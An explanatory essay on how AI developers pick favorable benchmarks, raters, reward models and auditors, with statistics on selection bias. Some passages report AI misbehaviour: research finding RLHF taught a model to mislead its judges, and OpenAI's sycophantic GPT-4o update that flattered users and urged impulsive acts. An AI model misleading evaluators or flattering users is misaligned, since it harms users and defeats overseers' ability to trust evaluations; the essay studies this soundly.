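# How AI developers choose favorable benchmarks, evaluators and reward models

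## The points at which a developer chooses its own judges

A company that builds an AI model usually decides who and what will judge it. It picks the people whose ratings are used to train the model and the tests whose scores go into the launch announcement. If an outside firm examines the model, the company has usually picked that firm too. Evaluator shopping means choosing among possible judges of a model (benchmarks, raters, reward models, outside firms) in a way that favors those that give better results, whether or not this is intentional. This is a concern for oversight because if a company tends to keep the judges that score its models well and drop the others, the standard can slip even when everyone involved acts in good faith.

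### How ratings shape a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or piece of a word in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. At that stage, the model continues whatever text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one such model wrote George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, some government announcements and a remark about the calendar for 2009. Another model, which had been trained further, answered in two sentences and stopped.

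Part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a reward model, fitted to human ratings, scores highly. The developer first trains the model on examples of questions and good answers until it follows instructions. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Comparison works well because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. These people form the rater pool, the group whose judgments of model outputs the developer uses for training or testing.

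The developer uses their judgments to train the reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how good the answer is. The language model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The number has a definite meaning. The usual way of fitting a reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, takes the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two answers and puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

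$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. The scores are based on what the people in the pool chose, not on truth or usefulness, so they reflect those people's habits as well as their good sense. Lambert warns that a preference for long answers, certain formatting or flattery can pass from the ratings into the finished model.

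Not every developer follows these steps exactly, but whichever method a company uses, someone there decides where the judgments come from. A statistical treatment with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), covers methods such as direct preference optimization, which train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Other AI models now supply many of the comparisons that people once made, and in mathematics and code a program can often check the answer directly. Lambert writes that the leading laboratories still treat their human ratings as a competitive advantage.

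### How developers test the finished model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, describe a benchmark as having a test dataset, a task and a metric. The test dataset is separate from the training data and typically pairs each input with the right answer. The task is the kind of problem to solve, and the metric turns the model's outputs into a score. A multiple-choice exam with an answer key and a percentage mark is a simple example.

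Developers run benchmarks repeatedly while building a model because the tests are cheap and quick and show whether a change helped. At launch, they use the same scores to advertise the model. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. Regulators also use benchmarks to help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

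A single result can also affect the whole field, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987 the best AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods on a speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defense research agency. The result helped bring on a long slump in interest and funding. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, and set off the boom in deep learning.

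A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by one benchmark or by users' votes. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor sees two answers from unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena uses these votes to rank the models.

A third-party evaluator is an organization other than the developer that tests a model, whoever pays for the test. Government institutes, nonprofits and commercial firms all do this work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit more strictly, as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims. They judged that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist for the leading developers in December 2025, though they count a few outside reviews as early examples of the lowest grade of audit.

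### Five choices between the first rating and the launch

1. The developer chooses whose ratings to train on. The team that runs post-training (everything after the initial training on text, RLHF included) hires a data vendor or recruits raters itself, and settles the written instructions that they follow. Cost, speed and expertise are all respectable reasons to favor one pool over another. In Lambert's account a small six-week contract runs to about $500,000, and raters who can judge mathematics or code need booking weeks ahead. Outsiders see very little of this. Lambert counts the collection of ratings among the most opaque parts of RLHF and knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose makers have released all their human ratings together with the methods for collecting them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of a project that scores developers on disclosure,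 reports that in 2023 every company it covered was opaque about its training data and the labor behind it. A year later several companies clarified that they used no human labor to create that data.

2. It chooses which reward model to keep. The same team can train several candidates, from different ratings or with different settings, and has to settle on one. The natural check is how often a candidate's scores agree with human choices on comparisons that played no part in its training. Beyond that the team must use its judgment, since Lambert finds no firmly established best practice and says that much depends on the application. Some reward models are public, and groups without the money for ratings use them. Those behind the leading commercial models mostly stay inside the company, where an outsider can neither test them nor learn how many others the team tried.

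3. It chooses which variant to enter on a leaderboard. A variant is one of several candidate versions of a model that a developer could release or submit. Training leaves behind a series of saved versions, and small changes in data or settings produce more. Research and product staff have to say which one goes out, and picking the one that users like best in trials is ordinary product work. The public sees one name and one rank. Unless the developer or the leaderboard's operator publishes the number of variants, nobody outside can tell whether the entry was the only candidate or the best of twenty. Here the judge stays the same and the developer picks the contestant, but the published number still comes from the pairing that turned out best.

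4. It chooses which benchmarks to report. Researchers run the tests, and together with communications staff they decide which results go into the announcement. Leaving some out is unavoidable, and sensible when a benchmark no longer separates models: as scores approach 100%, the questions that remain are the hardest ones and the ones with wrong answer keys. A reader sees the table and nothing of the tests that missed the cut. Providers can publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and leave the weaker results undisclosed, as *GardenBench* (2026) points out. Truong, Wang and colleagues add that developers often have private benchmarks that outside evaluators cannot use. Nor, according to Lambert, does any laboratory disclose which public benchmarks it has kept away from during training so as to have an honest test at the end.

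5. It chooses which outside evaluator to hire. Senior managers and safety staff make this decision, and they negotiate what the evaluator may examine. They have good grounds for being selective, because few organizations have the expertise and a company cannot hand an unreleased model to everyone who asks. But Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, the contracts were typically one-off and confidential, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Some system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside their models, did not even name the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot go "shopping for favorable auditors".

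Readers of launch announcements can learn a little more about the fourth choice by comparing several companies' tables. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) did this to find the benchmarks most worth checking for errors. It took the tables from five release reports, including Anthropic's for Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's for GPT-5.4, and kept only benchmarks that at least two reports cited, on the reasoning that a test several developers chose independently is probably not just one company's favorite. This filter removes unusual choices but not benchmarks on which every company's model scores too well.

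### When a choice becomes shopping

Northlake, an invented company, tries out two rating vendors in the months before it launches a model. Vendor A's raters prefer the new model's answers to the old model's 61% of the time, and vendor B's raters 54% of the time. A is also cheaper, so Northlake hires it. Northlake then trains the model against two reward models and keeps the reward model whose results A's raters liked better. It builds eight variants and enters the one with the best in-house scores on a leaderboard, where it comes third. It runs fourteen benchmarks and publishes nine, leaving out two that it considers outdated and three on which a rival leads. Two firms bid for the safety review, and Northlake hires the one it used last year, whose report arrived on time and raised few problems.

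Every number on Northlake's launch page is accurate, but the page misleads by leaving out five benchmark scores, seven variants and the ratings from one vendor whose raters were less enthusiastic. A score chosen because it was the best of several also tends to overstate what it is meant to measure, even when each measurement was made honestly. This effect is known as selection bias.

Northlake could have made these choices without anyone intending the result. Five different people could have made the five decisions, each for a decent reason. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) similarly says that benchmark designers under pressure for impressive results may pick examples that favor a particular type of model, "intentionally or not". It is more useful to ask what Northlake would have done if the results had been reversed than to ask about its motives. If it would have paid more for vendor B had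 B's raters been the ones at 61%, then it chose its vendor based on the score rather than the price.

Shopping differs from training on test answers, which researchers call contamination. A contaminated score is a bad measurement because the questions were in the model's training data. This often happens by accident, when a developer collects web pages that contain a benchmark. Lambert reports that the team behind the open model Tülu 3 searched popular training datasets for eight-token sequences (a token is a word or piece of one) that also occurred in benchmark questions. They found overlaps in several datasets, including one between NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems, and the benchmark MATH. Anyone with access to the training data can run such a search. Others can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the score falls.

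Inventing results is fraud, and rerunning the test can expose it. But neither a rerun nor a search for leaked questions would find anything wrong with Northlake's nine scores. To discover that the company had picked favorable scores to report, an outsider would need a list of everything it tried.

### Selection in training and selection by the organization

Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In AI development, both the training algorithm and the company that runs it optimize for the measure.

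Gradient-level selection is the tendency of training to strengthen whatever behavior the current judge scores highly. (The gradient is the quantity the algorithm uses to work out how to adjust the model.) If a reward model gives slightly higher scores to longer answers, each adjustment makes long answers a little more likely, and after thousands of adjustments the model being trained pads its answers, even though no one at the company decided that it should.

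Institutional selection is the pressure that arises when an organization keeps or drops judges according to the results they give. Suppose the developer of the padded model tries two new rating vendors, one of which instructs its raters to mark padding down. The model looks worse under that vendor, so the developer signs with the other. It has kept a lenient judge, one that gives credit for something other than real quality or misses faults that a stricter judge would catch. Such decisions are far less frequent than adjustments in training, and they are made through meetings and contracts, so people can inspect and change the rule behind them.

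Whether institutional selection makes gradient-level selection worse is an open question. It does in the padding example, where training produced the fault and the developer then dropped the vendor that would have caught it. Customers may complain about padded answers, however, which gives the developer a reason to return to the strict vendor. They won't complain about a fault they cannot see, such as a confident wrong answer in a field they do not know.

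## How much a score gains when the best of several is kept

The score that a judge gives a model has three parts. One is general quality, which any competent judge would credit. Another is fit to this judge's particular tastes: a coding benchmark may consist mostly of Python problems, and a rater pool may have a weakness for bullet points. The rest is chance, because another sample of questions or voters would have produced a slightly different number. For variant $i$,

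$$\text{score}_i = \text{quality}_i + \text{fit}_i + \text{chance}_i$$

Chance affects scores even on large leaderboards. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered two identical copies of one model on Arena, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069.

Good and bad luck cancel out over many tests of a variant that the developer chose beforehand, but not when the developer chooses whichever variant scored highest, because a top score is itself a sign of good luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in business decisions. A company compares several projects using estimates from, say, a $50,000 consulting study, because finding the true values would cost millions. Even if the estimates are right on average, a company that always takes the project with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated.

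The proof takes one line, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Write $s$ for an option's score and $v$ for its true value. Let $w$ be the option with the highest score and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$s_w - v_w \;\ge\; s_w - v_b \;\ge\; s_b - v_b$$

The left-hand step holds because no option has a higher true value than $b$, and the right-hand step holds because no option has a higher score than $w$. If the scores are unbiased, the final quantity averages zero, so the winner's overestimate averages zero or more. The errors don't have to be independent or follow a particular distribution.

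### The best of several variants

The size of the effect does depend on the shape. Suppose the scores of $N$ variants are independent draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that all $N$ fall below some value is the probability that one does, raised to the power $N$. From this it follows that the expected highest score is

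$$\mu + c_N\,\sigma, \qquad c_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ the probability of a draw below $x$. In general, $c_N$ has no simple exact formula, but a computer can evaluate the integral, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the values.

Suppose the real differences between a developer's variants, in quality and fit combined, have a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance error has a standard deviation of 6. The variances of independent parts add, so the observed scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 + 36}$, or about 11.7. With ten variants, the winner leads the average by $1.54 \times 11.7$, or about 18 points. Each part contributes to that lead in proportion to its variance, so real differences account for 100/136 of it, or about 13 points, and chance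 accounts for the other 5. If the developer tested the winner again on fresh questions of the same kind, it should expect a lead of about 13 points.

| Variants tried | Factor $c_N$ | Winner's expected lead | Real differences | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 26 | 19 | 7 |

The first few extra variants add the most. The factor never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, which grows very slowly, so a developer gains about as much by going from 10 variants to 20 as from 20 to 50.

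The example probably overstates the role of chance in one respect, because variants of one model usually answer the same questions and so share some of their chance error. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chosen option's estimate is too high on average. If the errors always go the same way, that chance falls to 50% and the bias disappears. If all ten variants in the example shared three-quarters of the chance variance, the 6 points of error would have the effect of 3.

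The bias is also largest when the options are nearly equal, as they often are when a developer chooses between late versions of one model. With three options and errors of standard deviation 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85 if all three are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 if they are two apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007). Because of a simulation error, their original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases, so the bias shrinks more slowly than those figures suggested.

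Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much chance inflates the top score on 14 AI benchmarks. They drew random samples of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling for sample size, they estimated that the top score was overstated by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two entries were tied at 79.2% in February 2026, and the estimated overstatement was 0.9 points. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

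Xu and colleagues also checked their method by splitting each benchmark in two. On average across the benchmarks, the model that ranked first on one half scored 2.38 points lower on the other, and their correction cut this error to 0.73 points. All of this bias comes from ranking many entries on a limited set of tasks. If a developer had also picked its entry by score from several private variants, that would add further bias that the correction doesn't cover.

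Developers can select among prompts as well as models. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The top prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference figure that gives weight to every prompt on the shortlist, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Part of that gap is real, because some prompts are better than others. Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing the prompt on some of the questions and scoring it on the rest. Those scores averaged 0.7 to 0.9 points below the top prompt's own score, and this difference is a better guide to how much of the gain is due to chance.

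### Fit to one judge

The same judge would find the 13 points of real difference in the worked example again, but some of them reflect how well the winner fits that judge's tastes rather than how good it is. Suppose that quality varies between the variants with a standard deviation of 8 and fit with a standard deviation of 6, which gives a combined standard deviation of 10. The winner's 18-point lead then consists of about 8 points of quality, 5 of fit and 5 of luck. A judge whose tastes had nothing in common with the first judge's would see a lead of only about 8 points.

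Of these two distortions, more testing reduces only luck. Four times as many questions would halve the chance error, from 6 points to 3. The winner's lead would fall to about 16 points, of which 9.4 would be quality, 5.3 fit and 1.3 luck. Fit would grow slightly, because with less noise the developer could more reliably find the variant that suits this judge. The quality of the chosen variant would also rise, so the extra testing would be worthwhile. But the developer would need a different judge to measure how much of the lead is fit.

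*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) makes a similar point about systematic error in general. Using separate data for choosing and for checking protects against luck, but not against an error that both sets of data share. In the paper's constructed example, a model predicts the results of different treatments, and the analyst follows good practice: the past treatments were assigned at random, the model is accurate overall, and the data for choosing and checking are separate. But the model is wrong in a region with few observations, and the treatment it predicts to be best lies in that region, so none of the promised benefit is real.

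### One model and several judges

The same arithmetic applies when the model stays fixed and the developer chooses among judges. If $K$ judges assess one model, the score from judge $j$ is

$$\text{score}_j = \text{quality} + \text{leniency}_j + \text{chance}_j$$

where leniency is how much more generously judge $j$ treats this model than the average of the $K$ judges does. Suppose leniency has a standard deviation of 8 points and chance error again 6, so that the scores have a standard deviation of 10. With five judges, the kindest score exceeds the average by $1.16 \times 10$, or 11.6 points. About 7.4 of these are leniency and 4.2 are luck. None are quality, because the model was the same throughout.

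A developer that chooses the best of ten variants gives its customers a better model, even if the score overstates the improvement. Choosing the most lenient of five judges raises the score without improving the model.

Adding questions reduces the gain even less here. With four times as many questions per judge, the highest score exceeds the average by 9.9 points instead of 11.6, but the part due to the judge's leniency rises from 7.4 points to 8.7. With unlimited questions, the excess settles at 9.3 points, all of it due to leniency. Longer tests make each score more precise, which also makes it easier to identify the most lenient judge.

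The calculation measures leniency relative to the judges the developer tried, so it leaves out any fault they all share. If all five give credit for confident wrong answers, their average score is already too high, and the 11.6 points are added to that average. The developer gains little by choosing among judges that agree closely.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this regressional Goodhart in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for the gap between the measure and the goal, and they regard this as unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems to be the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. The formula above does not cover the three other kinds that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish.

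In extremal Goodhart, very high scores come from conditions in which the usual link between score and quality no longer holds. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies when this happens in a model where the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, the effect is weak. But if large errors are common enough compared with large differences in quality, a higher score goes with lower quality among the very top scores. A benchmark with a rare loophole worth 40 points could behave like this, since the top entry would probably be the one that used the loophole.

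Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that scores long answers higher because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on its score then produces the padding described earlier.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A testing firm that sees developers return to lenient evaluators has a similar reason to become lenient itself. The formula treats the judges as fixed, so it would not account for this change.

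### Selecting without meaning to

The formula does not depend on what the developer intended. Gelman and Loken (2013) make the same argument about published research in *The garden of forking paths*. They think that a researcher more often runs a single reasonable analysis, but would have run a different, equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently. Researchers rarely run many analyses and report the best one, they think, though people often blame misleading results on this kind of "fishing".

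One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study of whether men's arm size, in combination with social class, predicts their views on redistributing wealth. The researchers found no significant effect among their American subjects when they used the questions from the Danish part of the study. They then removed two questions as unreliable in an American context, and the effect became significant. Gelman and Loken accept that there may have been good reasons to remove the questions, but they object that the decision depended on the data.

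Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who relies on a significance level has to accept being asked what they would have done with other data, even if the question can seem unfair, because a significance level is already a statement about what would happen with other data. The same applies to a benchmark score, so it helps to ask what Northlake would have done if its results had been reversed.

Developers can inflate a score without comparing runs if they recheck only results that look too low. Suppose a team runs a benchmark once and accepts the score if it is at least as high as the model's true level. If the score is lower, the team looks for a fault in the setup, fixes something that turns out not to matter, and reruns the test on fresh questions. It then accepts the second score whatever it is. Half the time, the team keeps a first score that is above the true level by an average of 0.8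 standard deviations. The other half of the time, it keeps a second score whose average error is zero. The reported score is therefore too high by an average of 0.4 standard deviations, or 2.4 points if chance error has a standard deviation of 6 points. Running every test twice and keeping the better score would add an average of 3.4 points, so rechecking only low scores produces about 70% of that gain.

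When a team investigates a low score, it sometimes finds a real fault in the setup, and fixing that fault makes the score more accurate. But setups also have faults that raise scores, such as a grading program that passes empty answers. A team that investigates only disappointing results will leave those faults in place.

Dropping tests raises a score in much the same way. Suppose a team publishes the average of ten tests, whose scores vary around the model's general level with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the team removes the lowest score because that test "looks broken", without checking the other nine for faults, the published average rises by 1.7 points.

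Gelman and Loken also describe a more sophisticated version of the same mistake. A researcher with several reasonable measures may argue, perhaps correctly, that the one showing a significant effect is the least noisy, and then wrongly draw conclusions from it alone. Similarly, a developer could argue that the rater pool most enthusiastic about its new model must be the best at noticing improvements.

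A team that did all this on purpose would get the same inflation from the same number of attempts. It might also make more attempts or look for judges that disagree widely, and either would raise the score further. Intent matters more for what happens afterwards. People reasonably blame a team that set out to mislead them more than one that fooled itself. An honest team will probably still have its discarded runs and show them to anyone who asks, but a dishonest one has reason to delete them. An honest team may need only a better routine, such as checking every result in the same way or hiding the score from the person who decides whether a test is broken. Preventing deliberate shopping requires giving outsiders access to the records and penalizing teams that hide them.

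### Who can discount the score

A reader who knows how many attempts a score was chosen from can correct for the selection. Suppose a developer announces a score of 78, with the same spread of results as in the first worked example. The best estimate of a repeat score is 78 if the developer tried one variant, 73 if it tried ten, and 71 if it tried fifty. For a score from the most lenient of the five judges described above, subtracting 11.6 points estimates what the average judge would have given.

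A reader with the full list of scores can make a better estimate. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand, which pulls extreme results toward the middle. In the example with ten variants, this means keeping about 74% of the winner's lead over the average. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. Much of the information is in the list, which shows the average and the spread, and the number of questions gives a rough idea of the chance error. But the reader would need results from other judges to tell how much of the winner's lead is fit to this one benchmark.

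A reader who sees only the 78 cannot tell which of these corrections to apply. Taking five points off every developer's score would be too harsh on a developer that tested one variant and too lenient on one that tested fifty. It would also give developers less reason to test only one variant.

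## Choosing whose ratings count

Developers often use people's ratings both to train a model and to show that it has improved. Each decision about who belongs in the rater pool, from recruitment to changing vendors, can make the pool more lenient.

### Recruiting and screening raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Applicants took a test in which they flagged sensitive content and ranked model answers. OpenAI favored applicants whose choices matched those of its researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement.

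A screen like this removes people who read carelessly or misunderstand the task. A small team can also ask the researchers about hard cases, as OpenAI's contractors did in a shared chat room. But testing for agreement with staff also favors people who share the staff's blind spots. The 75% cutoff was also demanding. In an earlier project on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a rater can miss the cutoff by holding an opinion that another researcher shares.

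Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their choice of raters had skewed the results in the model's favor. They hired a second group from the same vendors, gave it no screening test and used none of its ratings for training. This group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened raters. The researchers also split the training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they were trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out, a difference of less than three points. Both results count against a large screening effect, but they would not reveal a fault shared by everyone the two vendors supplied.

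Developers have disclosed much less about the raters for more recent models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, lists the ages, education and locations of the InstructGPT raters but found nothing further from OpenAI on hiring or screening for GPT-4 and later work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a short passage on crowd workers' tasks, pay and working conditions, but it doesn't explain how they are selected. Rater pools have also grown. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and outside vendors vetted them. Researchers cannot know 50,000 people as well as OpenAI's team knew its 40 InstructGPT raters, so much of the selection probably depends on the vendors' rules.

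### Writing the instructions

Developers give raters instructions on which faults to count. Detailed instructions make ratings more consistent and let a developer enforce standards that raters might not apply on their own. They can also directly affect how the model behaves. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward humility about what one can know, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved.

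OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The evaluation was therefore stricter than the training on the points the researchers said they cared about most. A developer seeking a favorable result would instead make the evaluation more lenient, for example by telling raters to ignore length after learning that its new model pads its answers.

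Developers revise raters' instructions during a project for good reasons, and OpenAI did so as it came to understand the task better. But if the instructions change between the ratings of two models, those ratings are no longer comparable. Developers could measure how much of an apparent improvement came from the new instructions by having raters use them to judge some of the old model's answers again.

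### Dropping raters who disagree

According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), developers' standard way to screen raters is to check whether they agree with one another on the same example and whether they agree with experts. People who click at random fail both checks, but a minority who notice something the others miss may fail them too.

Suppose that 80 of 100 raters prefer a new model's answers 60% of the time, while the other 20, who look up the facts, prefer them 40% of the time. Together, the raters prefer the new model 56% of the time. The fact-checkers disagree with the majority unusually often, so a filter based on agreement among raters removes them and raises the figure to 60%. A filter based on agreement with experts would keep the fact-checkers if the experts look up facts too, but it would bias the result further toward the new model if the experts are staff who already like it.

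The benefit of such filters can be small. In the summaries project, leaving out workers with poor agreement rates did not help, but taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Majority voting keeps everyone in the pool, although it still overrides the minority on each question. It also costs three times as much, which is why Ouyang and colleagues had only one person label most comparisons. They point out that several labels per example would at least have shown where the raters disagreed.

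### What careful raters still miss

Screening raters cannot remove a mistake that most careful people make. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) looked for such mistakes among crowdworkers who were native English speakers with perfect approval records. One group marked 900 texts for ten types of error, such as false statements, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. Another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated that, of the ten types, refusals lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

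In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger in assertive answers. The crowdworkers also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers counted fewer. Assertiveness and overall quality scores correlated at 0.68, though this alone doesn't show which caused the other. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they describe their own markings as a useful estimate but not strictly unbiased.

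To check that these crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different question, and the workers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. A developer whose raters pass the same check could still train its model to sound confident. Hosking and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence of this in Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, which wrote more assertively than other models at the same quality score.

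*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. The researchers used reading questions and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. Expert judges recruited from Upwork and universities assessed answers the model gave before and after RLHF. To compare the two versions fairly, the researchers measured how often judges accepted wrong answers, using only problems that both versions got wrong. They report that RLHF made the model better at misleading its judges on both tasks, although nobody had intended this.

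Judges who miss errors can inflate a model's rating. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training. Judges approve 45 of the right answers each time, but the number of wrong answers they approve rises from 20 to 30. Approval therefore rises from 65% to 75%, entirely because the judges missed more errors. If the developer also chooses raters by how much they like the trained model, it will tend to choose those who miss the most errors.

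### Experts, crowds and users

Experts can catch errors that laypeople miss, but they are scarce and expensive, and in-house experts may have helped build the model. Crowdworkers are easier to hire in large numbers, but they have to guess what the person who wrote a prompt wanted. Users know what they wanted and react to the model in real use, but they may reward an answer because it pleases them.

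Some developers also consult selected customers. Anthropic writes in *Behind the model launch* that early testers "directly inform what version of the model Anthropic ultimately ships" and that not all of their feedback on Opus 4.6 was glowing. These customers try the model on their own work, which makes them demanding judges in some respects. But a developer that invites only satisfied customers would hear less about why other customers left.

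In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide between users and experts who disagreed about an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. It described what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and, on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily) in check.

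The standard tests before launch, including those of the model's behavior, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the in-house experts who try out each model by hand said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in tone and style. The experts did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company weighed these subjective doubts against the favorable numbers and launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

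The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests draw on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and thumbs ratings also helped train this update. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably earn them, whether or not its answers are good. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose ratings trained it, since the result shows only that the model learned to fit their ratings.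 OpenAI's expert testers were closer to a held-out judge, one that played no part in training or selecting the model. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it sought a favorable judge, but when the two judgments conflicted, it followed the one that was favorable and easier to quantify.

In its first post, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let more users try models before launch. More user testing of the same kind might not have helped, because the users in the A/B test had liked the model. In its second post, which dealt more directly with the decision, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking launches based on qualitative evidence of problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good.

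### Changing vendors

A developer may change vendors because of price, languages or fraud, but the new raters' preferences can also change the model's score. At Northlake, vendor A's raters preferred the new model 61% of the time and vendor B's 54%. If each figure came from 1,000 independent comparisons, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the 7-point gap probably reflects a real difference in how the two groups judge. We can't tell from the percentages which group judges better.

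Northlake could test both vendors' raters on pairs in which it already knows the better answer, such as a plain correct answer and a confident wrong one. If A's raters choose the wrong answer 30% of the time and B's 15%, A's enthusiasm is at least partly leniency. If the figures are reversed, Northlake has a good reason to hire A. The test pairs have to include the faults that the new model is likely to have, or both vendors could pass and still differ in how well they catch those faults.

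### Asking the staff

Developers sometimes survey their own employees to inform safety decisions. Under Anthropic's policy, a model reaches a threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic must then make a case that it has dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 technical staff, drawn mainly from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool. It would treat the threshold as not reached if fewer than half thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. None of the 18 thought the model had crossed the threshold.

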